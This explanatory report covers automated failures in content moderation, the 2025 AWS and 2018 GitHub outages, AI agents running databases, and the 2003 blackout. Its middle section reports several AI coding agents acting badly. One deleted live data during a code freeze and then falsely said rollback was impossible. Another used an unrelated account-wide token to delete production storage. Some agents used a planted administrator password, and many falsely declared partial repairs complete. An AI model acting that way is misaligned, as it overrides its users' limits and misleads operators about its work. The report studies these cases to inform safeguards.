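In March 2026 Meta said it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. In one of its earlier tests, language models had detected fake celebrity accounts better than its existing software and human reviewers. Meta expects to need less human review over the next few years. Social Media Today reports that Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in the report published in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the next one.

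Meta also plans to use AI to measure the prevalence of harmful content. If similar models removed posts and labelled the samples used to measure prevalence, a coded insult that both models missed would count as harmless, and the official figure could improve while users saw more abuse.

TikTok's moderation was already highly automated and has changed less in the past year. Its software made 93.8% of about 112 million removals without human review in the second half of 2025. The share was 94.1% of about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. These percentages cover removed uploads, while the 91% in the database covers every kind of restriction. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) reports 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. None of these figures measure changes in the quality of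 decisions.

### What a random sample would add

An independent body could estimate the error rate of removals by reviewing a random sample of them, whether or not anyone had complained. Reviewers would need the post, its context and the rule in force at the time. They should not know what the platform had decided, so the body could mix in posts that the platform had left up. Several reviewers should judge each post so that the body can also measure how often they disagree.

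The sample can be fairly small. If reviewers found that 10% of 1,000 randomly chosen removals were wrong, the true error rate would very probably lie between 8% and 12%, whether the platform had removed one million posts or 100 million. A separate estimate for each of the EU's 24 official languages would require reviewing 24,000 posts, about eight times as many as Appeals Centre Europe reviewed in a year. A regulator could start with the few languages where appeals or accuracy tests suggest the worst problems.

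Missed violations are harder to count because they are rare. At the 0.29% rate that researchers found for hateful tweets, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 29 hateful ones. The body could instead sample more heavily from posts that a classifier scored highly, then weight the results to represent all posts. It should still include some low-scoring posts, since these would include violations the classifier fails to detect.

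Repeating the exercise with the same instructions and a shared set of test posts would show whether a policy change such as Meta's had reduced errors or only coincided with new labelling. It would also check the precision that platforms report for themselves.

Access to the content is the main obstacle, as the suspension disputes show. The Transparency Database cannot supply it, so platforms would have to keep removed posts long enough to be sampled and hand over the ones selected. The DSA already lets approved researchers request platforms' internal data to study certain risks. To draw a random sample, they would have to choose posts from a complete list of decisions. The gaps between the database and the reports suggest that several platforms do not yet publish such a list.

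## Investigations of cloud outages caused by automation

A company's report on a major outage can run to several thousand words and include a timeline, the faulty mechanism and the planned repairs, whereas an entry in the Transparency Database describes one decision in a few fields. Amazon published such a report on its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, and GitHub, which hosts software projects, published one on its outage of October 2018. In both cases, software meant to keep a service running interrupted it. Both reports describe conventional automation that follows fixed rules, not machine learning.

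### How DynamoDB lost its addresses

Programs reach Amazon's database service DynamoDB through a fixed name. The Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, translates this name into the numerical addresses of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and their capacity changes constantly, so software keeps the directory up to date.

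AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* explains that this software has two parts. The Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan listing them and the share of traffic each should receive. Three Enactors, each in a separate zone of the region, apply the plans to Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. One Enactor could do all the work, and the other two are there in case it fails.

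Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through DynamoDB's names. It needed a lock for each name, so that two Enactors couldn't change the same entry at once. If another Enactor held the lock, it waited and tried again. AWS's report says only that one Enactor met "unusually high delays" at this stage. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, gave more detail at AWS's re:Invent conference later that year. According to an automatically generated transcript of his talk, published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, this Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell further behind with each wait.

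Suppose the delayed Enactor was applying plan 110, which was the newest when it made its check. The failure then unfolded as follows:

1. The Planner wrote many more plans, and a second Enactor applied plan 145 to every name.
2. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied so that Route 53 does not run out of room for records.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaced plan 145 with plan 110, relying on a check that was now out of date.
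4. The clean-up deleted plan 110 because of its age, and every address for the name disappeared with it.

From 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October, Route 53 answered queries about DynamoDB's domain name without reporting an error, but the answers contained no addresses, so programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB.

The designers had expected an Enactor to apply an old plan occasionally, which was harmless in itself because a newer plan would soon replace it. They had not anticipated a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the fault in a formal model. The fault appears when receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up are modelled as separate steps, but it cannot occur when the model treats an Enactor's work as one uninterrupted step.

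AWS had no formal model of this system before the outage. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog that reviewed Howard's talk, reports that engineers built one afterwards and found no race condition in the original design. Later software changes had introduced the race condition. Checking only the original design would therefore have missed the fault. To catch it, AWS would have had to keep the model up to date with the code.

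### Why the automation could not repair itself

Normally an Enactor would soon have applied another plan and restored the addresses. But each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that an operator could quickly go back to it, and Route 53 had to accept both changes or neither. The current plan no longer existed, so the Enactor had nothing to point to. Its code could not handle this case, and every further update by any Enactor failed.

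Surfing Complexity lists five mechanisms that combined with the race condition to cause the outage: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. Engineers had added all five to make the system more reliable. Reviewers who examined each mechanism separately in an assurance case would probably have accepted them all.

Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. The responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. The records had long machine-generated identifiers, which tired people found hard to tell apart. Many of the team's recovery tools also needed a working Enactor. The engineers could have restored the addresses without these tools, but they saved time by repairing some internal tools first.

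### Why restoring the database was not enough

DynamoDB was unreachable for just under three hours, but the whole event lasted about fourteen and a half. The table gives the main times.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's main name in the region loses its addresses |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the addresses, but new servers still cannot start |
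| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the server-management software |
| 5:28 AM | Some new servers start, but their network settings arrive late |
| 5:30 AM | Some load balancers begin to show more connection errors |
| 5:38 AM | Engineers finish switching off the DNS automation worldwide |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 AM | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
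| 1:50 PM | Server launches recover fully |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

For each physical machine, EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a *lease*, a time-limited record that a management program controls the machine. The program renews the lease by checking the machine every few minutes, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. During the DynamoDB outage, leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

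When DynamoDB returned, the management program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out. Suppose it can renew 100 leases a second and each attempt expires after five minutes. If it works on 60,000 leases at once, renewing them takes ten minutes, so every attempt expires and the program starts again. If engineers admit only 20,000 at a time, each batch finishes in 200 seconds, before the attempts expire.

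AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". It is a metastable failure, a kind of persistent overload that proofs of replication protocols don't cover. Restoring DynamoDB removed the trigger, but the repeated lease attempts kept the overload going, which Lexmond (2023) calls a sustaining effect in *We're Still Down*. Engineers had no established recovery procedure and tried several measures before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied the queues.

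Amazon had experienced a similar failure ten years earlier. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts in the US-East Region* describes how a brief network problem in September 2015 led many storage servers to request their data assignments from a central service at once. When responses took too long, the affected servers automatically withdrew from service and tried again. About 55% of customers' requests to DynamoDB failed. Engineers could not add capacity to the central service until they paused the storage servers' requests. AWS then enlarged that service and relaxed its time limits, but in 2025 the separate software that managed EC2's leases showed a similar weakness.

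The late network settings caused the next failure. The health-check program that load balancers rely on was putting new servers into use before their settings arrived. Its checks then alternately failed and passed, even where the equipment was healthy, so it repeatedly removed machines and returned them. The extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered automatic failovers that took capacity out of service in entire zones. If an application uses 60% of its capacity in each of three zones, two zones can carry the full load at 90%, but one zone alone would need 180% of its capacity.

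Engineers switched off automatic failover because it was removing healthy equipment. This returned all healthy capacity to use, and the connection errors subsided. The load balancers then had no automatic protection against a real zone failure for about four and a half hours, which was a reasonable risk because false alarms were already harming customers.

Automatic repair also worsened an outage at Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service. When a machine's credentials expired, Redshift's software tried to replace the machine. No replacement could start, so some databases got stuck partway through the change and could not answer queries.

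### GitHub's failover in October 2018

At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance work disconnected GitHub's main East Coast data centre from its network hub for 43 seconds. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains how this led to 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service. Orchestrator, the program that selected which copy of each database accepted changes, ran on machines at several sites, which used the Raft consensus protocol to agree on its decisions. The machines outside the data centre formed a majority and switched the databases to accept changes at their West Coast copies.

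Raft kept Orchestrator's machines in agreement about where the leaders should be, but it did not control the copying of data between the databases. The East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of changes that never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest clusters. When the link returned, applications began sending new changes to the West Coast, so each site held changes that the other lacked.

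By the time engineers had chosen a course, the West Coast databases held more than 30 minutes of new data. Returning to the East Coast immediately would have discarded it. Leaving the leaders in the west preserved the data but made GitHub unusable for many people, because East Coast applications could not handle a cross-country round trip for most database calls. GitHub put data integrity before availability. It also paused the building of users' websites and the sending of webhooks, which are automatic notices to other software.

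Engineers then rebuilt the East Coast databases from backups, which took hours because some held several terabytes. GitHub had tested the restoration procedure daily but had never rebuilt an entire cluster this way. The East Coast databases were the primary copies again by 11:12 UTC, but dozens of read-only copies were still hours behind, so users saw inconsistent information. The read-only copies caught up more slowly as people in Europe and America started work and made new changes. GitHub's public estimate of two hours had assumed a steady rate.

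Recovery took about 2,000 times as long as the network break. Waiting would have been much better, but Orchestrator had no information showing that the link would return within a minute. GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from moving leadership between regions. If an entire data centre fails, a person must now approve the move, and users may be unable to save changes in the meantime. That delay seems acceptable when the applications cannot run properly from the other coast. GitHub was also redesigning its service to survive the loss of a data centre, which would weaken the case for the ban.

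### Checks, capacity limits and off switches

Every update already confirmed, in the same transaction, that the Enactor still held the lock. Comparing plan numbers at that point would have stopped the old plan. Alternatively, the clean-up could have skipped any plan in use, provided it made the check and the deletion in one transaction. This would also protect against old plans that became active for some other reason. An interlock could reject any change that left DynamoDB's main name without addresses.

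According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, a 2017 outage began when an employee following an established procedure entered one value incorrectly, causing a tool to remove far more servers than intended. Two essential parts of the storage service S3 needed a full restart, and S3 did not work normally again for more than four hours. AWS then changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and never to take any part of S3 below its minimum capacity.

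Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 70. A tool that can remove five every ten minutes would take about an hour to reach that minimum, which gives staff time to notice a mistake. But if 40 servers really fail, the minimum forces the tool to leave ten broken ones in use, and roughly one request in seven will fail. Removing all 40 would leave 60 servers with the work of 70, and the overload could stop the whole service.

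AWS said in 2017 that it was checking whether its other operational tools had similar safeguards. But it announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during an automatic failover only after the October 2025 outage. The audit either did not cover this automation or did not lead to a sufficient limit.

Staff also need to practise recovery without the automation. By 2017, AWS had not fully restarted the affected parts of S3 in its larger regions for many years, and the restart that year took longer than expected. AWS began building tests of EC2's lease recovery after the 2025 outage, and GitHub planned to cause failures deliberately to see how its systems responded. These exercises address the problem Bainbridge identified, that operators of reliable automation get little practice at taking over.

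AWS could switch off the Planner and Enactors in every region, which left the existing addresses in place. It had fixed the race condition by 22 October and had the automation running again worldwide by 28 October. While it was off, the software could not adjust capacity, which Howard considered acceptable because DynamoDB does not need extra capacity urgently. However, engineers did not finish switching it off until nearly six hours after the failure began, and before then the same race condition could have occurred in other regions. Switching it off also could not fix the problem in Northern Virginia, where it would only have preserved an empty entry. An off switch is most useful when combined with a tested way to restore the last good state.

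### Company reports as evidence

Only Amazon could have explained what the Enactors did. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) uses outside monitoring of networks and services, which can show when a service became unreachable but not which program deleted a plan. Amazon's report is credible because it includes embarrassing details, such as the lack of a recovery procedure for EC2.

Outsiders who analyse such an outage rely heavily on the company's account. Younas and the later TLA+ model reproduced the race from Amazon's description, which shows that the described sequence is possible but does not independently confirm that it happened. Retelling can also introduce errors. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely wrote that the Planner had begun producing plans much faster, but AWS says only that it continued to produce them.

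Amazon published its report within three days, whereas it took four months after a similarly large outage in 2023. Gergely praised the speed but thought key details were missing, including why one Enactor was slow, why another deleted all the addresses and whether anything similar had happened before. Howard explained the repeated lock failures and the purpose of the clean-up in his talk. He also admitted that the report's phrases "unusual delays" and "inconsistent state" were too vague.

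Even Amazon's engineers found the sequence of events hard to reconstruct, because their logs did not record it clearly. They used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to search logs from three systems. The first failure they found this way came more than a minute after the outage began, so it was an effect rather than the cause, but finding it helped them narrow their search.

The company responsible for an outage also decides how to describe the damage. Amazon says the event ended at 2:20 PM on 20 October, but according to its own report, operators restored the last affected Redshift databases at 4:05 AM the next day. The report does not estimate customers' losses. CRN's *Amazon’s Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And ‘Apology’* cites a preliminary estimate by the risk analysts CyberCube that insured losses could reach $581 million.

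During its outage, GitHub (2018) told users that no data was lost. Its later analysis repeated that no user data had been lost, although engineers were still working out which unreplicated changes they could reconcile automatically and which they would need to contact users about. GitHub had also dropped about 200,000 webhook notices that expired while waiting for delivery. The analysis is better evidence than the original statement because it includes the facts readers need to question that claim.

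Companies also choose which outages to report. AWS promises a public summary when an event has "broad and significant customer impact" and meets one of several technical conditions. These include total power failure, significant network failure, the failure of a significant percentage of the requests that manage its services, and effects on a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure. The criteria do not define a significant percentage, so AWS decides. AWS keeps each summary available for at least five years, and its list contains 18 summaries from April 2011 to October 2025.

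Publication may also depend on outside pressure. A month after a different outage, Data Center Knowledge found no summary, and a spokesperson said AWS does not publish one for every event. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Handling a Regional Outage* claims that its coverage helped lead AWS to publish a report.

The 18 summaries are a useful source of failures to test for, but they cannot be used to estimate how often automation fails because they leave out smaller incidents and the many occasions when automatic failover worked. When the Financial Times linked a later interruption of a single service to an AI tool, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls in a brief statement.

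## AI agents that run databases and cloud services

The software behind the October 2025 Amazon outage could carry out only the few operations its engineers had programmed, whereas a language-model agent with an administrator's password can issue any command the database accepts. Companies also use machine-learning programs to tune databases and detect faults, and these are much easier to limit than agents.

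### Tuning, diagnosing and acting

A database has many settings, such as how much memory it reserves for recently used data. A tuning program measures the database's speed at a few values of a setting, uses a model to predict its speed at others and tries the most promising one. On a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, an engineer might let the program reserve between 16 and 40 gigabytes. Within those limits, a bad choice slows some queries until the program restores the old value.

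By default, Microsoft's Azure SQL Database can return to an earlier method of running a query without approval if the newer one proves slower. It decides this by a fixed comparison, not machine learning. Customers can also let it create and remove indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. It then measures the effect and reverses changes that do not help.

Fault-detection models learn the normal pattern of a service's traffic, errors and delays, and raise an alarm when new measurements differ from it. Amazon introduced one such product, DevOps Guru, in 2020. It recommends fixes but leaves staff to carry them out, so a wrong recommendation does harm only if somebody acts on it.

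Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, offers a language-model agent that can manage services and diagnose failed deployments. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that this agent works through a specific set of tools and holds every destructive operation for the user to review, which implies that it can do less dangerous work without approval. These limits do not apply to a general coding agent that a customer runs on their own computer, as one Railway customer discovered in April 2026.

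### Benchmarks for repairing cloud faults

Researchers test agents by giving them a fault to diagnose or repair. Two early benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, use running cloud applications, while in OpenRCA, agents use recorded data to find the causes of 335 failures. As Fu, Drabla and colleagues explain in *Incident-Arena* (2026), AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench accepts one if the alarm clears. An agent might clear an alarm about a long queue by deleting the orders waiting in it.

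Agents do well on some of the newer tests. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates on SREGym, which has 90 tasks on live systems, reached 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair. But a correct diagnosis can still rest on poor evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. Fu and colleagues note that it reports 76% accuracy in naming the root cause but an "evidence-closure rate" of only 38%, which they take as a sign that many diagnoses lack support.

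Incident-Arena is stricter. It has 20 repair tasks across an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat service. The agent has an hour, after which error rates and delays must stay within normal limits under continuing traffic, and the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger. The agent must also leave protected data intact and change nothing outside the permitted scope. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of its runs. At that rate, if it worked alone on 20 such incidents, about seven repairs would fail, though this is a rough estimate because each configuration tried each task only three times.

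Finding the fault was often easier than fixing it. The median time to a first correct action was 3.3 minutes, but agents failed 672 of the 1,638 runs in which they carried out every step of the reference repair. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, in some cases because the agent set a limit correctly and then raised it too far. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised the average pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost.

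On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 runs, and in 549 of those runs they declared the repair complete. An agent's report of success is therefore weak evidence of recovery, which operators should measure separately.

Results are much worse when faults overlap. Tian and colleagues injected about 60 faults in an hour, with roughly six active at a time, and called on the agent every two minutes. The score gave equal weight to three tasks: linking a fault to its alarms, locating it, and repairing it within the 4 to 12 minutes before the test removed it. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, almost all of it from the first two tasks. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in the main runs, and several left users with worse service than doing nothing would have.

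A fixed-rule program with no language model came second with 33.5. The winner also used fixed rules to group alarms and called a language model only once per turn. However, the schedule was far heavier than a normal hour's, and Tian and colleagues tested only two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither among the strongest available.

Agents also have difficulty repairing databases. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults in the database system PostgreSQL, while the best automated method repaired 17.9%. *DiagDBench* (2026), which recreates faults from manuals and companies' diagnosis records, also found persistent limitations in several database agents.

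### Vague instructions

Colleagues often give each other vague instructions, such as "delete the old one", and a person who is unsure can ask. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 routine tasks, each worded in 32 ways, and let them act without confirmation. When the instruction named the exact object, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe. With the vaguest references, 9% were safe, and agents changed a wrong object in 75%.

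The agents were barely more cautious when the stakes were higher. They acted in 64.0% of runs where the task was described as being on a shared or live system, compared with 65.5% where any damage would stay contained. The surrounding software mattered more. One OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program, but in only 10.5% in the rival program OpenCode. Most of the models were small, so the strongest current ones may behave better.

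### Four documented cases

| Case | Permission | Action | Recovery | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Access to the live database from a development tool | Deleted live data during a declared freeze | Rollback worked | The customer; Replit confirmed the deletion |
| Amazon, December 2025 | An engineer's role, broader than expected | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | Service returned after a reported 13 hours; use of backups unclear | Unnamed employees; Amazon disputes the cause |
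| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Authority to run infrastructure commands | Deleted the live database and its snapshots | Amazon found and restored a snapshot after 24 hours | The owner |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An account-wide token | Deleted the storage volume holding the live database | The hosting company recovered the data | The customer and the hosting company |

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database. It deleted the data, then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin later wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback had worked, while Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually. Either way, the agent's answer was wrong and could have led him to give up on recoverable data. Replit's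 chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases.

The facts of the Amazon case are harder to establish. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report of February 2026. Engineers reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes by itself, and it deleted and recreated an environment. Amazon says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blames a misconfigured role, but in its statement it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted anything. Employees also told the newspaper about a second outage, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false". Outsiders would need Amazon's internal review to settle either dispute.

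*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) gives the fullest sequence of events. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer.

1. Without the file, Terraform treated the live system as nonexistent and began to create duplicates.
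2. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old files across, and the agent loaded the old state file, which listed the live DataTalks.Club course platform.
4. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's destroy command. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

The command deleted the whole platform, including the database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found and restored a snapshot that Grigorev could not see. He blames himself. The agent had advised him to keep his new project separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

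At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) explains that the agent was working on a staging system, a copy used for tests, when a credential did not match. The agent found a token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to the whole Railway account.

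The founder wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on the volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware reports that the founder confirmed the recovery. Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

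In the "confession" mentioned in the founder's title, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate, so the record of commands is better evidence of what happened. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the agent gave no usable account of what happened in at least 20% of the trials in which it caused damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting.

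### What each safeguard prevents

*Least privilege* means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. Kaya and colleagues tested it by giving four small language models tasks such as freeing disk space, some of which contained traps. The table shows, for five database systems, the share of trials in which the model permanently destroyed or altered protected original records.

| Database system | Standard setup | Restricted permissions |
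|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 11.1% | 0% |
| MySQL | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Kafka | 3.2% | 0% |
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restrictions removed those commands. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted account could not delete tables but could still delete rows, as many applications must. In 6 of 36 trials of the disk-space task, PostgreSQL blocked agents from emptying or deleting a table and they deleted its rows instead. These results come from small models and from researchers who develop a database tool, but the mechanism does not depend on the size of the model or on who ran the tests.

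Limiting an agent to the permissions it needs, known as least privilege, fails if the agent can find a more powerful credential. The researchers left an administrator's password in a table, and agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials. The total was low partly because most agents never saw the password. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. Engineers should therefore keep powerful credentials out of any file or table the agent can read, and make tokens expire quickly.

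Separating test and live systems prevents a clean-up meant for one from reaching the other if each system has its own credentials, not just its own name. When Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes without using a model, neither restricted permissions nor a filter for dangerous commands stopped a staging clean-up from changing live data, because the same account could change both systems.

Requiring approval for irreversible commands gives a person the chance to stop the most damaging mistakes. Grigorev had that chance and missed it because the agent's message described the method and not what it would delete. A useful request would have named the course database. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may well be harmless, but frequent approval can become a habit, and automation bias makes a plausible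 request harder to refuse. Asking only about irreversible commands keeps the requests few enough to read. The database or cloud service should enforce the approval requirement, since an agent can disregard a written instruction.

Making changes in stages limits the damage from a bad setting or faulty software. An engineer might apply a change to a test copy, then to 5 servers out of 100, and continue only if errors stay low. A single database can't be deleted in stages, but a service can delay the final deletion, as Railway now does for 48 hours. Cassandra similarly takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. In tests of its standard setup, these snapshots reversed every loss, although each recovery attempt came only seconds after the mistake.

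Backups protect against mistakes that pass every other check. In the scripted tests, 17 of 21 mistakes on PostgreSQL caused permanent loss without a backup, and none did with the minimum backup its makers recommend. These conditions were ideal because nobody had added data since the backup. Grigorev's database disappeared at 11 PM, when a nightly backup made at 2 AM would lack 21 hours of changes unless the database also saved a log of them somewhere safe.

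The agent's account should not be able to delete the backups. Someone must also check that the backups work. Grigorev's system now does this every night by building a new database from the latest backup and running a query on it.

### Access-control failures or AI failures

Amazon says its misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. That argument is reasonable in all four cases, because a narrower permission would probably have prevented each deletion, and a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have done the same damage.

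However, the permission explains only why the deletion was possible. An ordinary script deletes a database because somebody wrote that command into it, but nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete anything. Abdelwahab, whose company had reason to blame the customer's agent, says the agent treated the deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

These incidents are failures of both access control and AI, because the damage depends on the model as well as its permissions. In the standard setups that Kaya and colleagues tested, the share of trials with permanent loss, including lost backup copies, ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model, about as wide a range as the one between database systems. Ji and colleagues ran three models in the same program on the same tasks, and the models changed a wrong object in 15.8%, 20.3% and 31.8% of runs. Permissions also matter, since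 the losses of original records on Valkey disappeared when only the permissions changed.

Access control is still the more dependable fix, because an engineer can verify that a role cannot delete a database, but no test can show that a model will never issue the command. However, an agent that frees disk space must be able to delete something, so good judgement is also needed. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which adds a second person's judgement. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say whether this applies to access by an agent.

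Amazon's comparison with other tools also doesn't show how often each makes such mistakes. A company could count destructive errors per thousand changes by agents and by engineers who have the same permissions and do similar work. If agents made five times as many, narrowing the role's permissions would still be the right first step, but it would be hard to call the incidents ordinary user error.

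## Investigations of blackouts and dark traffic signals

The devices that protect a power grid must be able to disconnect lines and generators, because equipment that stays connected in extreme conditions can melt or break. Engineers therefore can't remove that ability the way they can remove an agent's permission to delete a database. In North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, protective disconnections turned a local problem into a regional blackout. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power failure put out traffic signals, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road.

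The relays, alarms and generator controls involved in the two blackouts followed fixed rules, and neither investigation identified AI as a cause. Waymo's cars use machine learning, but the company attributes the trouble to a surge in the cars' requests for confirmation from its staff.

### Alarms that failed silently in 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

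| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit on Lake Erie shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 14:54 | The main and backup alarm servers are both down |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same |
| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis-Star line disconnects and starts the cascade |
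| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have shut down |

FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that sounded an alarm whenever a line opened or a measurement passed its limit. Shortly after 14:14, this software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until the buffers overflowed. The control system kept collecting accurate measurements, but it had no alarm to warn operators that this software had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

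At 14:41 the server that ran the alarms failed, and the control system automatically moved the stalled program intact to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. A standby machine protects against hardware failure but not against a fault that moves with the program. While both servers were down, operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three. Pens on the paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a straight line.

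The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, saw from its diagnostics that every program was running, and assumed they had solved the problem. But the alarms were still frozen, and an operator told them so at 15:42. Only a full restart of the control system would have fixed the fault. Staff discussed one that afternoon but decided against it, because it would have left the operators with even fewer functions at a dangerous moment.

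People outside the control room also warned the operators. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility American Electric Power called about a line that had opened and reclosed five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. A nuclear plant and two regional grid coordinators called later with further signs of trouble. The operators' response resembles automation bias, except that they trusted the absence of an alarm rather than a wrong suggestion.

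One of those coordinators, MISO, had software that could have revealed the danger. It estimated the state of the grid every five minutes, and MISO used the estimate to test what would happen if another component failed. At about 12:15 the estimate went wrong because the model showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the program then could not reach a solution because it had the wrong status for a second line. MISO's tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

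The three lines that touched trees were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow into space that should have been kept clear. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. After the first loss, the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion, but FirstEnergy did not run the calculation that would have shown this, partly because its staff did not know the line was out.

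According to the Task Force's simulations, FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed. That was about an eighth of the demand on its system, while the blackout eventually cut off 61,800 MW. The company had no automatic scheme for disconnecting that demand, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

### How relays spread the disturbance

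The most common relay on a transmission line continuously divides voltage by current:

apparent impedance = voltage / current

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio of voltage to current falls, and it falls further the closer the fault is to the relay. The relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers 80% of the line and trips it at once. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and trips after a longer delay, as a backup in case other relays or breakers fail.

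A heavy overload also lowers the voltage and raises the current. Before Sammis-Star disconnected, the voltage at its Star end was 90.8% of normal and the current was 120% of the line's rating. The apparent impedance was therefore 0.908 / 1.20, or about 76% of its value at normal voltage and full rated current. If FirstEnergy had disconnected the 1,500 MW, the voltage would have been 95.9% and the current 101%, giving an apparent impedance of about 95%.

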